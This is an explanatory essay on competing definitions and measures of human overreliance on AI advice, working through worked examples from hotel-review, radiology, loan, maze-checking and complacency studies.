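A hypothetical radiologist reads 100 scans with an AI's help. In 20 scans, her first answer is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. In another 10, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 0.7. By this measure, she underrelies eight times and overrelies three times. Schemmer and colleagues regard a perfect score of 1 on both ratios as a theoretical goal, because some of an AI's errors follow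 no pattern that a person could detect.

The other 70 scans, on which she and the AI agreed at first, are not counted. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for excluding such cases. If her first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. And if she abandons an answer that she and the AI shared, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the right word.

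Both reasons are sound, but leaving these cases out can miss some overreliance. If the radiologist overlooks a tumor and the AI's agreement stops her from taking a second look, the ratios don't include it. Under the traditional view this is overreliance, but so is agreeing with the AI when she would have missed the tumor however long she looked. An experimenter could estimate how many of the missed tumors a second look would have caught by having a comparison group look at each scan twice without advice.

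The two ratios need to be read together, because a high score on one may reflect only a general readiness to switch or to stay. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad, and who switches at random in 30 percent of disagreements, will have a relative AI reliance of 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. At 80 percent, the scores will be 0.8 and 0.2. For anyone who switches at random, the expected scores add up to 1. A sum above 1 means the person switched more often when switching was right. It does not prove that they noticed flaws in the advice, since people may feel less sure of their wrong answers and give them up more easily.

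As Casolin and colleagues explain, the dominance view uses the same kinds of cases but compares odds. Its measure of automation bias is:

[*O* / (*N* − *O*)] ÷ [*S* / (*N* − *S*)]

Here *O* is the number of right answers that people gave up for wrong advice, *S* is the number they kept despite wrong advice, and *N* is the total number of cases. A result above 1 indicates that the AI has a harmful influence. The radiologist's result is (3/97) ÷ (7/93), or 0.41. The result exceeds 1 only when *O* is larger than *S*, so people can give up nearly half of their right answers to wrong advice and still score below 1. That makes 1 a poor threshold for safety, though the measure can still show which of two designs misleads people more. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which Cabitza co-wrote, develops further measures of AI influence and applies them to 15,000 decisions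 by 330 clinicians.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on a task where they knew the right answers. They used 800 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented by paid crowd workers. A program trained to spot the fakes was right 86 percent of the time.

The researchers recruited 200 people online and analyzed results from 199. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 reviews. They read the plain text, decided whether it was genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. Then they saw the program's verdict and could change their answer. For 99 of the participants, the program also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict. Participants received €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer. The researchers did not give them a figure for the program's accuracy.

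The program was right on only half of the reviews that participants saw, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of four kinds: fakes the program caught, fakes it missed, genuine reviews it recognized and genuine reviews it took for fakes.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Final answers that were right | 53.94% | 56.30% |
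| Switched to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| Kept a right answer (relative self-reliance) | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 28.13% | 30.55% |

Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' verdict-only group switched to wrong advice in 28 percent of cases and to right advice in 30 percent, so they were about equally likely to switch whether the program was right or wrong. Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 1.01, almost exactly what random switching would produce. These figures do not support Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the group's 71.87 percent relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. Participants in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues were much better at choosing when to switch, since the published figures imply a relative AI reliance of about 0.59 and a relative self-reliance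 of about 0.83.

The highlighted words seem to have helped a little. People who saw them switched to correct advice more often, though the difference was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and their readiness to accept wrong advice barely changed. Their accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points between first and final answers, while the other group's fell by 1.56, a clearer difference (*p* = 0.02). If the highlights had merely made people more compliant, those people should have accepted more wrong advice too.

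Accuracy fell in the verdict-only group even though participants were slightly more likely to switch to right advice than to wrong advice, because they had more chances to be misled than to be corrected. They were initially right on 55.5 percent of the reviews and the program was right on 50 percent, so there were more reviews where only the participant was right than where only the program was.

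The ratios do not take account of how common each kind of case is, which can matter more than the ratios themselves. Suppose the verdict-only group had used the program on ordinary reviews, where it is right 86 percent of the time, and had switched at the same rates as in the experiment. If their errors were unrelated to the program's, they would have been right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent if they had always copied the program. Yet in the experiment, with the same two ratios, they would have done slightly better by ignoring the program.

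Schemmer and colleagues partly allow for this. They reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They give a condition for reaching that level, with *IA* for the number of cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, and *CA* for the reverse:

relative self-reliance × *IA* > (1 − relative AI reliance) × *CA*

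Meeting this condition only guarantees that the pair beats the AI. To beat the person as well, the mistakes that the AI helps correct must outnumber the ones it causes:

relative AI reliance × *CA* > (1 − relative self-reliance) × *IA*

The verdict-only group's final accuracy was above the program's 50 percent, which met the first condition, but below the group's own starting accuracy, which failed the second. In the other group, final accuracy was not significantly higher than people's accuracy alone. So neither group relied on the program appropriately by the researchers' definition.

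Hotel reviews are a hard test because people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fakes, so they have little knowledge for judging the advice. Schemmer and colleagues add that asking participants for a first answer may have made them stick with it, which could explain why they accepted so little correct advice.

### A clear score and a link to harm

The outcome standard is attractive mainly because it gives a clear score. Two researchers with the same answer key and records will count the same number of cases, without guessing what participants were thinking. This makes designs easy to compare. Casolin and colleagues had 274 people work with different kinds of explanations for an AI's advice. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice. A designer who only asked users which explanations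 were clearest might have chosen the ones that misled people most.

Von Felten and colleagues used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios to study how a flaw in an AI affects reliance. They gave participants advice from two versions of the disease program, one of which had learned from data containing too many dengue cases. They found that this imbalance interfered with people's ability to adjust their reliance to the quality of the advice.

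The standard also reflects why people worry about overreliance, which is that following wrong advice can cause harm. A patient can be harmed if a doctor gives up a correct cancer diagnosis because an AI reports a clear scan. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a programmer harms a company by accepting AI-written code with a security hole. A hospital could score as safe on a measure that ignored whether the advice was wrong, even if its doctors repeatedly accepted wrong diagnoses.

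Counting the cases in which people accept wrong advice treats every error as equally harmful, whether the advice was a film recommendation or a dosage. A hospital could weight each error by its consequences, but its staff would have to agree on the weights, and the score would be somewhat less clear.

### Identical loans, opposite verdicts

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object that under an outcome-based definition, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the result is in. They ask whether seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the treatment happened to go badly. Choosing that doctor was sensible despite the bad result.

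Their second objection concerns two identical loan applications. The program predicts that both applicants will repay, and the officer approves both. One applicant repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the officer relied appropriately on the program in the first case and overrelied on it in the second, although neither the officer nor the program could have told the two apart.

Defenders of the standard can reply that the score is meant to be totaled over many decisions. Suppose the loan officer who accepted 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, had been handling identical applications. By that standard, the officer overrelied 10 times, but one who rejected all 100 would have underrelied 90 times. The totals correctly show that following the program was better than rejecting its advice, even though whether each decision counts as an error depends on luck.

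This answers much of the objection, but the ten cases of overreliance remain. Since the applications are identical, even a careful officer could not have avoided these cases without also turning away good borrowers. A bank that treated the ten as a fault and told its officers to reduce the number would make their decisions worse. The total is useful for comparing officers who handle similar applications, but it does not show how much any of them could improve.

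Using averages to defend the outcome standard can also mislead if they leave out how often the advice is wrong. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. Deferring to the AI when unsure seems obviously appropriate, but the outcome standard counts it as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. Over 100,000 cases, someone who always deferred would make about one mistake, compared with about 40,000 if they worked alone. Overreliance would be a negligible share of all cases but 100 percent of the cases with wrong advice. The person's relative self-reliance would be zero, the worst possible score.

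Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate the quantity of reliance, or how much of the advice people follow, from its quality, or how well they choose which advice to follow. In their example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows its advice on 7. If those are the 7 it got right, all ten final decisions are right. If the person instead follows all three wrong recommendations and rejects three right ones, only four final decisions are right. The quantity of reliance is the same in both cases, so a count of how often people follow advice would not show the difference.

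Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest a definition of overreliance for whole sets of decisions: following a larger share of the advice than is correct. In their example, that means following more than 7 of the 10 recommendations. Anyone who does so must accept at least one wrong recommendation. But this doesn't mean that they should follow fewer. By the researchers' own calculation, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and who follows 70 percent of it, can expect to be right 58 percent of the time:

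0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Following all of the advice would raise that to 70 percent, so the person who "overrelies" would do better than the one who follows exactly the right amount.

Another reply is to use "overreliance" without suggesting blame, as the name of a type of error. Doctors do this when a medical test wrongly indicates a disease and they call the result a false positive without accusing anyone of carelessness. It would then not be strange for two identical loans to receive different labels, since one approval turned out to be an error and the other did not. But "over" implies that the officer should have relied less, and managers who see high overreliance figures will want to retrain someone. "Accepted wrong advice" describes the same event without that implication. Fok and Weld would keep the implication but define overreliance by whether the AI could have been expected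 to do better than the person.

### Avery and Blake

Fok and Weld's last example concerns two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with the help of a very poor AI. Alone, Avery is right 80 percent of the time and Blake 50 percent. The AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but it explains its answers so well that both can always tell when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Their expected accuracies are:

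Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Both teams rely on the AI almost perfectly by the outcome standard, but one is right 82 percent of the time and the other 55 percent. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should pay more attention to how well the team performs.

This is a good reason not to substitute a reliance score for accuracy, but a weak objection to the score itself. Avery and Blake treat the advice the same way, and the gap in their accuracy comes from their skill at sorting images, so a measure of reliance ought to give them the same score. An employer who saw both their reliance and accuracy scores would learn that Blake needs training in the task, not in how to use the AI.

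The example shows a problem with the traditional labels. Blake rejects the AI's wrong answers, which make up 90 percent of cases, and then gets half of those images wrong without help, so the advice and the final answer are both wrong in 45 percent of all cases. Under the table of eight combinations, every such case counts as overreliance, even though Blake has followed no wrong advice. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers need to record whether the final answer matches the advice, as well as whether each is right.

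### Advice without a correct answer

All of these scores depend on knowing the correct answer, which people at work often don't. Missing answers can also distort the count. If a loan officer rejects an applicant because a program wrongly predicted a default, the bank never learns that the applicant would have repaid. Its count of overreliance will include bad loans made on the program's advice but leave out good borrowers it turned away.

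Other questions have no agreed answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that research on overreliance has concentrated on fields with clear criteria, such as medicine and programming, while people also ask chatbots for help with life choices, creative work and ethical judgments. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may know a year later whether they are happier, but not how staying would have turned out. They may still have deferred to the chatbot too readily. Ibrahim and colleagues write that this kind of overreliance is harder to detect but may matter more, since uncritical agreement with a chatbot can affect a person's well-being, identity and autonomy.

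Advice can also be partly right. A chatbot might summarize an employment contract in ten statements and get only the notice period wrong. If a researcher marks the whole summary as wrong, an employee who accepts it counts as overrelying, even though rejecting it would mean discarding nine accurate statements. Marking each statement separately is fairer, though the notice period probably matters more than the other nine together.

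Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have tested the existing measures mostly on tasks where people accept or reject a single answer. People who use generative AI often do neither. An employee who checks the summary against the contract, corrects the notice period and keeps the rest has relied on the chatbot for most of the work, but fits none of the eight combinations.

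## Should overreliance be defined by what was the better bet at the time?

Under the expectation standard, reliance is appropriate if following the advice was the better bet on the information available at the time. A loan officer who approves two identical applications on a program's advice gets the same verdict for both, even if only one applicant later defaults. The verdict depends on how often the program is right about such applications, how often the officer would be right alone, and how much each kind of mistake costs. How the officer reached the decision doesn't matter, so someone who makes a good bet out of habit also meets the standard.

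### Gains, losses and expected performance

Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an aid when a rational decision maker would ignore it to maximize gains or minimize losses. They cite Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for the term, but that paper's definition of misuse doesn't mention gains or losses.

People have to make this choice from estimates. Dzindolet and colleagues propose that operators judge an aid's "perceived utility" by comparing how reliable it seems with how reliable they think they are. Overestimating that utility may lead to misuse, and underestimating it may lead to disuse. Feedback can help, since disuse fell when experimenters showed people that the aid had done better than they had on the soldier photographs. But Dzindolet and colleagues concede that the "actual" ability of the aid and the operator is never known, and their own experiment still measured misuse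 by outcomes.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sorted the mistakes behind bad choices into three kinds. In a recognition error, the operator does not realize they have a choice, like a clerk who doesn't know that the program's figure can be overridden. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how good the options are. In an action error, the operator knowingly picks the worse option. A warning about the program's accuracy could correct an appraisal error but not the clerk's recognition error, because the clerk still wouldn't know that overriding the figure is possible.

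For Fok and Weld, reliance is appropriate if a person accepts a recommendation when the AI is expected to outperform them, and rejects it otherwise. They call this strategy-graded reliance and list four kinds of information on which the expectation might rest:

- **Past performance alone.** If the AI has been right more often than the person, the person always defers to it. The pair can then do no better than the AI.
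- **Past performance and the details of the case.** Experienced photographers often override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it can go wrong.
- **Past performance and the recommendation itself.** Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones.
- **Past performance and the AI's explanation.** Fok and Weld think this rarely improves on the recommendation alone, unless the explanation lets the person verify the answer.

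Whether relying on automation was a good bet can depend on what information we consider. A photographer who leaves the automatic exposure on in snow has made a good bet if we consider only the camera's general record, but a bad one if we also consider the snow.

### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the standard into quantities that researchers can calculate. They assume that a person forms an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then chooses between them. The person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two differ:

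reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

To decide whether this switch rate is too high, Guo and colleagues compare it with the reliance level of an ideal reasoner who has the same information: the case, both answers and any explanation. The ideal reasoner knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. People overrely if their reliance level is above the ideal reasoner's, and underrely if it is below.

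Guo and colleagues argue that the outcome standard leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people helped by an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers count errors by the outcome standard, most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less.

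Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no scans. The AI is right on 70 of them, but nothing about the scans shows which. The radiologist follows it on 80 scans, chosen at random. On average, she accepts wrong advice 24 times and rejects right advice 14 times, so she is right on 62 scans. By the outcome standard, she mostly overrelies. If she had followed the AI every time, she would have been right on 70 scans, although she would have accepted wrong advice 30 times. An ideal reasoner with her information would always follow the AI, so by Guo and colleagues' definition she underrelies.

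"Contradiction" is a strong word, since she does make both kinds of error. The counts become misleading when a hospital assumes the larger one shows what she needs to correct and tells her to follow the AI less.

### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Now suppose the radiologist can tell two types of scan apart. When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right on 54 of 60 type A scans and 16 of 40 type B scans, so it is still right on 70 overall. She follows it on 55 type A scans and 25 type B scans, chosen at random within each type. Each question has only two answers, so when they disagree and the AI is wrong, she is right. The table gives the expected number of right answers under different policies.

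| Policy | Right on type A (60 scans) | Right on type B (40 scans) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Always follow the AI | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Follow the AI on type A only (ideal reasoner) | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Follow it on all of type A and 20 of type B | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Follow it on 55 of type A and 25 of type B (the radiologist) | 50 | 19 | 69 |

The ideal reasoner's reliance level is 60 percent and the radiologist's is 80 percent, so she now overrelies on the AI. She follows it as often as before, and its overall accuracy is the same. The verdict has changed because she now has information she could use to decide when to reject its advice.

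Guo and colleagues split her shortfall into two losses. They divide each loss by the ideal reasoner's gain over the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and never following it. Here that gain is 78 − 70, or 8 points.

Reliance loss is the cost of following the AI the wrong number of times. The best anyone could do while following it 80 times is 74, by choosing all of type A and 20 scans of type B:

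reliance loss = (78 − 74) / 8 = 0.5

Discrimination loss is the cost of choosing the wrong cases to follow. The radiologist scored 69 where someone with the same reliance level could have scored 74:

discrimination loss = (74 − 69) / 8 = 0.625

The losses add up to 1.125, which is more than 1 because she did worse than if she had always followed the AI.

Both losses are needed because someone can have the ideal reliance level and still choose badly. A person who followed the AI on all 40 type B scans and only 20 of type A would match the ideal level of 60 percent, but would be right on only 38 scans. By Guo and colleagues' definition, this person neither overrelies nor underrelies. Fok and Weld judge each choice separately, and would count each decision to follow the AI on type B as overreliance.

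Guo and colleagues measure the losses in points rather than by how far reliance is from the ideal level, because the same distance can matter a great deal or not at all. For example, if neither the person nor the AI knows anything about the subject, every level of reliance gives the same poor result.

Guo and colleagues separated the losses and reached a different interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations did not improve their scores, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more than the ideal reasoner would have, but this caused little of the loss, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's general trust in the AI would therefore have helped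 less than showing them where it was likely to fail.

They also reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have led participants to follow the AI at a more appropriate rate, without helping them choose when to follow it.

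These definitions suit experiments in which an AI predicts one of a fixed set of labels, the kind Ibrahim and colleagues describe as typical of research on AI-assisted decisions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions fit numerical estimates less well, because people often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's.

### Is the answer worth checking?

People can also check an AI's answer before accepting it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats this as a third option, alongside solving the problem alone and accepting the answer unchecked. Checking takes time and effort, so accepting an answer unchecked can be the better bet even when the answer might be wrong.

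*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people's reliance on an AI depended on how much effort it took to check its suggestions. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made this less common on the largest mazes, where it saved the most effort, but not on the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and did not help. In a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

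In another of these experiments, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable result of how people think.

They still count every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance, but some of those choices may have been good bets. If checking a maze takes 30 seconds and always reveals the right exit, it raises the chance of being right from 80 to 100 percent. At the lower rate of pay, that is worth 0.2 cents per maze, or 24 cents an hour, so a participant who cares only about money and time has little reason to check. At the higher rate, checking earns $12 an hour.

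Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking stops being worthwhile. An AI's draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is an error, a worker takes *κ* minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to fix it. An error that gets through costs *c* minutes later. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about *q*/*κ*, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if:

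*q* > *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to fix, or 600 to deal with later. A worker should accept drafts unchecked if the AI's error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

If the AI's drafts contain errors 5 percent of the time, the worker should check each one for about nine minutes. By then, the probability of an undiscovered error has fallen to 0.85 percent, and further checking isn't worth the time. So even a worker who checks for the right length of time will let through an error in about 1 draft in 118. Each of those counts as overreliance under the outcome standard.

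Trusting the AI too much loses more time than trusting it too little. In the same example, if the AI's true error rate is above about 8.5 percent, a worker who believes it makes a tenth as many errors as it does loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. A worker who believes it makes ten times as many loses 7 minutes. The figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but in the alternatives Lijo tried, too much trust never led to fewer missed errors.

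Checking is not always the better choice. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) examined whether language models could decide when to test an imperfect partner before working with it. Skipping the test was the better option in 32 of 74 scenarios, because the test cost more than the information was worth.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

People should sometimes reject advice that is almost certainly right, because following it if it is wrong would do much more harm than rejecting it if it is right. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) studied community health workers in rural India, who visit families and decide when to refer patients for care. These workers risk mistakes such as missing a case of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, or sending someone to the hospital unnecessarily.

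Suppose a missed case does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip. A chatbot advises against a referral, and such advice is right 95 percent of the time. Following the advice has an expected harm of 0.05 × 50, or 2.5, while referring the patient anyway has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. By the expectation standard, a worker who follows the advice overrelies on it, even though the patient is probably healthy.

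Following advice that is usually wrong can also be the better bet. If the chatbot recommends a referral and such recommendations are right only 10 percent of the time, the worker should still follow the advice, because the expected harm is 0.9 for a referral and 5 for staying home. With these harm values, a referral is the better bet whenever the chance of preeclampsia exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

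Fok and Weld's advice to rely on whoever is most likely to be correct would give the wrong answer in both cases. Dzindolet and colleagues' comparison of gains and losses gives the right answer, as does Guo and colleagues' use of payoffs, provided that someone assigns a number to the harm from each mistake.

Higher stakes justify more checking but not always less reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that when failure carries severe penalties, people will work harder and use automation less, which can be disuse. They mention Gulf War soldiers who told interviewers they had turned off their automated systems. If a system was more accurate than a tired soldier, turning it off was a mistake because the stakes were so high.

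### Whose information counts?

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information available when the person decides. But "available" can mean several things.

If "the better bet at the time" means whatever the person believed was the better bet, no sincere misjudgment can count as overreliance. The lawyers who submitted a brief full of invented cases believed the cases were real, so submitting it would count as a good bet. This reading also excludes appraisal errors, which Beck and colleagues regard as a main source of misuse.

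If the information available at the time includes everything a perfect reasoner could extract from the case, the standard is too demanding for people and hard to calculate. Every hotel review or exam question is different, so nobody can look up how often an AI has been right about a particular one. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues treated each answer as if it were fully predictable from its case. Their ideal reasoner therefore knew every answer in advance, which reintroduces hindsight into a standard designed to exclude it. They acknowledge this and describe the result as an upper limit on the ideal score. They also reached the same conclusions with a second method, which groups similar cases and estimates how well the AI does on each group.

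A more reasonable reading includes what the person knew and what they could have found out with an effort worth making. The officers of the Royal Majesty had good experience with their GPS, but they could have compared it with the second receiver on the bridge, which would have taken little effort given the danger of running aground. By this reading, they were probably already overrelying on the GPS before the antenna cable came loose.

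Finding out how reliable an AI is can take a lot of checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* assumes that users learn how reliable an AI is only when they verify its answers, and that unverified use makes them too optimistic. Lijo calculates that a worker would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the AI's error rate was below 0.85 percent. Few people check that many drafts before they stop checking.

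Published tests can provide some of the information, but the results vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, includes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partially. In October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68 percent. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 70 percent.

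The probability that a given answer is wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on its hallucination rate. Imagine two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the other 40 questions and declines the rest, so about 2.6 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. The other guesses wrongly on 70 percent of those 40 questions and declines the rest, so about 32 percent of its answers are wrong. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 60 to deal with if it gets through. By Lijo's formula, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 10 percent. Accepting every answer unchecked is therefore a good bet with the first model and overreliance with the second.

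That person may not know which kind of model they are using. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or appearance, and good results with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Whether the user's old habit should count as overreliance from the first day depends on whether they could reasonably have learned of the change. Benchmark scores only partly help the user judge the new model, because everyday questions may be much easier than the test's or concern a subject the test leaves out.

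### Whose goals count?

The person who decides whether to check is often not the one harmed by a mistake. If an insurance clerk needs five minutes to check a recommendation and an error would harm only the customer, checking is never worthwhile for the clerk, though it may be well worthwhile for the customer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker's benefit and the institution's benefit separately, so the same choice can be good for one and bad for the other.

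Researchers face the same problem when they judge participants. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an experimenter may assume a payoff that the participant does not share. In the soldier-detection studies, some participants turned down an aid they knew to be far more accurate. This was an action error if they wanted to earn as much as possible, but not if they thought it fairer to be paid for their own work and accepted the lower expected pay.

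Some goals are also hard to express as a payoff. The health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study must balance government protocols against what families will accept, and cannot force anyone to go to the hospital. A chatbot might correctly advise a worker to insist on a hospital visit, and she might ignore the advice because she expects the family to refuse and stop letting her in. Judged by the protocol, she underrelies on the chatbot, but she may be making the better bet for the patient's health over the rest of the pregnancy.

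Anyone who applies the expectation standard therefore has to say whose gains and losses count. In the insurance clerk's case, the answer also affects the remedy. If the customer's losses count, the company could give the clerk paid time for checking, or it could bear the cost of errors itself, which would give its managers a reason to want the checks done.

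## Should overreliance be defined by the reasoning behind a choice?

Suppose a loan officer approves an application on a program's advice without opening the file, and the applicant repays. Under the outcome standard, this is appropriate reliance. It is also appropriate under the expectation standard if following the program had the better expected outcome. Yet many people would say that the officer relied on the program too much and was lucky that the applicant repaid. The reasoning standard fits this view, because under it, whether reliance is appropriate depends on how a person reached a choice, for example whether they checked what they should have.

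If the program is right about 95 of every 100 such applications, a good result is no surprise, so "lucky" isn't quite the right word for the officer. But the officer would have approved the loan just as quickly if the file had shown that the applicant was bankrupt. A colleague who read the file before approving the same loan would have noticed the bankruptcy, and so could have caught a mistake that the officer would have missed.

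### What the machine's cue replaces

Automation bias is an older concept that is also defined by the reasoning behind a choice. Mosier and Skitka defined it as using a machine's cue in place of seeking and weighing information oneself, whether or not the cue is right. A loan officer who approves applications unread when a machine recommends them therefore shows automation bias on the good loans as well as the bad ones.

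Researchers usually detect automation bias through two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Both are outcomes, so researchers have to infer from them how the person was thinking, and that inference can be wrong. A person may follow wrong advice after a thorough check that found no problem. Someone who never checks will make neither error as long as the machine is right.

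Commission errors can also arise in two ways. Some people accept a recommendation without looking at anything else. This closely resembles complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for. Others look at the evidence against the recommendation but give it too little weight. A record of what people looked at would reveal the first problem but not the second. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer heard the lookouts' reports but did not act on them, so a lack of information does not explain his failure in those last hours.

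### How often should a monitor look?

We can say that someone monitors too little only if we know how much monitoring is enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experiments on complacency lacked such a standard. In their 1993 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues counted the failures that participants missed, but even a person who divides attention perfectly between several tasks will miss some. Moray and Inagaki said that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person looked at the automated task less often than an optimal monitor would.

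In a hypothetical task, a fault shows on a meter for ten seconds and then clears. The operator also has to steer, and every glance at the meter makes the steering a little worse. If the best compromise is one glance every 20 seconds, an optimal monitor catches half the faults. An operator who glances every 25 seconds catches 40 percent. This operator misses 60 percent of the faults, but only 10 percentage points of that come from looking too rarely. Another operator, who glances every 12 seconds, catches 83 percent and seems admirably alert, but steers worse than necessary.

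*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can calculate how efficient a participant's strategy is. It implies that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This would make sense if faults lasted only ten seconds and the operator had to catch them all, because the operator would then have to look at least every ten seconds whether the automation missed two faults or seven.

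Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but that they became more efficient over time. According to the paper, this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, which one would expect to grow as people get used to a machine that rarely fails.

Reliability has a different effect in Lijo's calculation for checking an AI's drafts, where a lower error rate makes less checking worthwhile. Each model may suit its own task. An accusation of complacency therefore depends on the accuser's model of good monitoring, and many accusers don't have one.

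Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey responded in a 2010 review, accepting that complacency means monitoring less often than some standard but adding that it must visibly affect performance, usually through a missed failure. One way to judge performance is to compare it with how well people detect faults when they do all the monitoring themselves. This benchmark is easy to measure but demanding, because automation is often meant to free people's attention for other work, and an operator who watches as closely as before gains little.

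The definition also requires a visible effect, so complacency depends partly on outcomes. A crew that checks a receiver too rarely would not be complacent by this definition if the receiver never failed, even though the crew behaves exactly like one that is complacent.

### Comparing what people check with what they need

Manzey's group in Berlin developed a more direct measure. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that normally ran by itself. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The experimenters knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could compare these with the readings participants opened. For example, if four readings would confirm a blocked valve and a participant opened three of them, they did 75 percent of the necessary checking.

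In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method and found that participants checked too little. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially poorly. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more.

A companion experiment suggests that such training has narrow effects. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied 24 people. During training, some experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and were no better at rejecting wrong ones, apparently because they had learned only that the alarm could fail.

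The main advantage of measuring whether people check an aid is that it works even while the aid is right. An employer using the outcome standard would have had nothing to count on the Royal Majesty for three and a half years. A record showing that officers never compared the two receivers could have revealed the problem within weeks.

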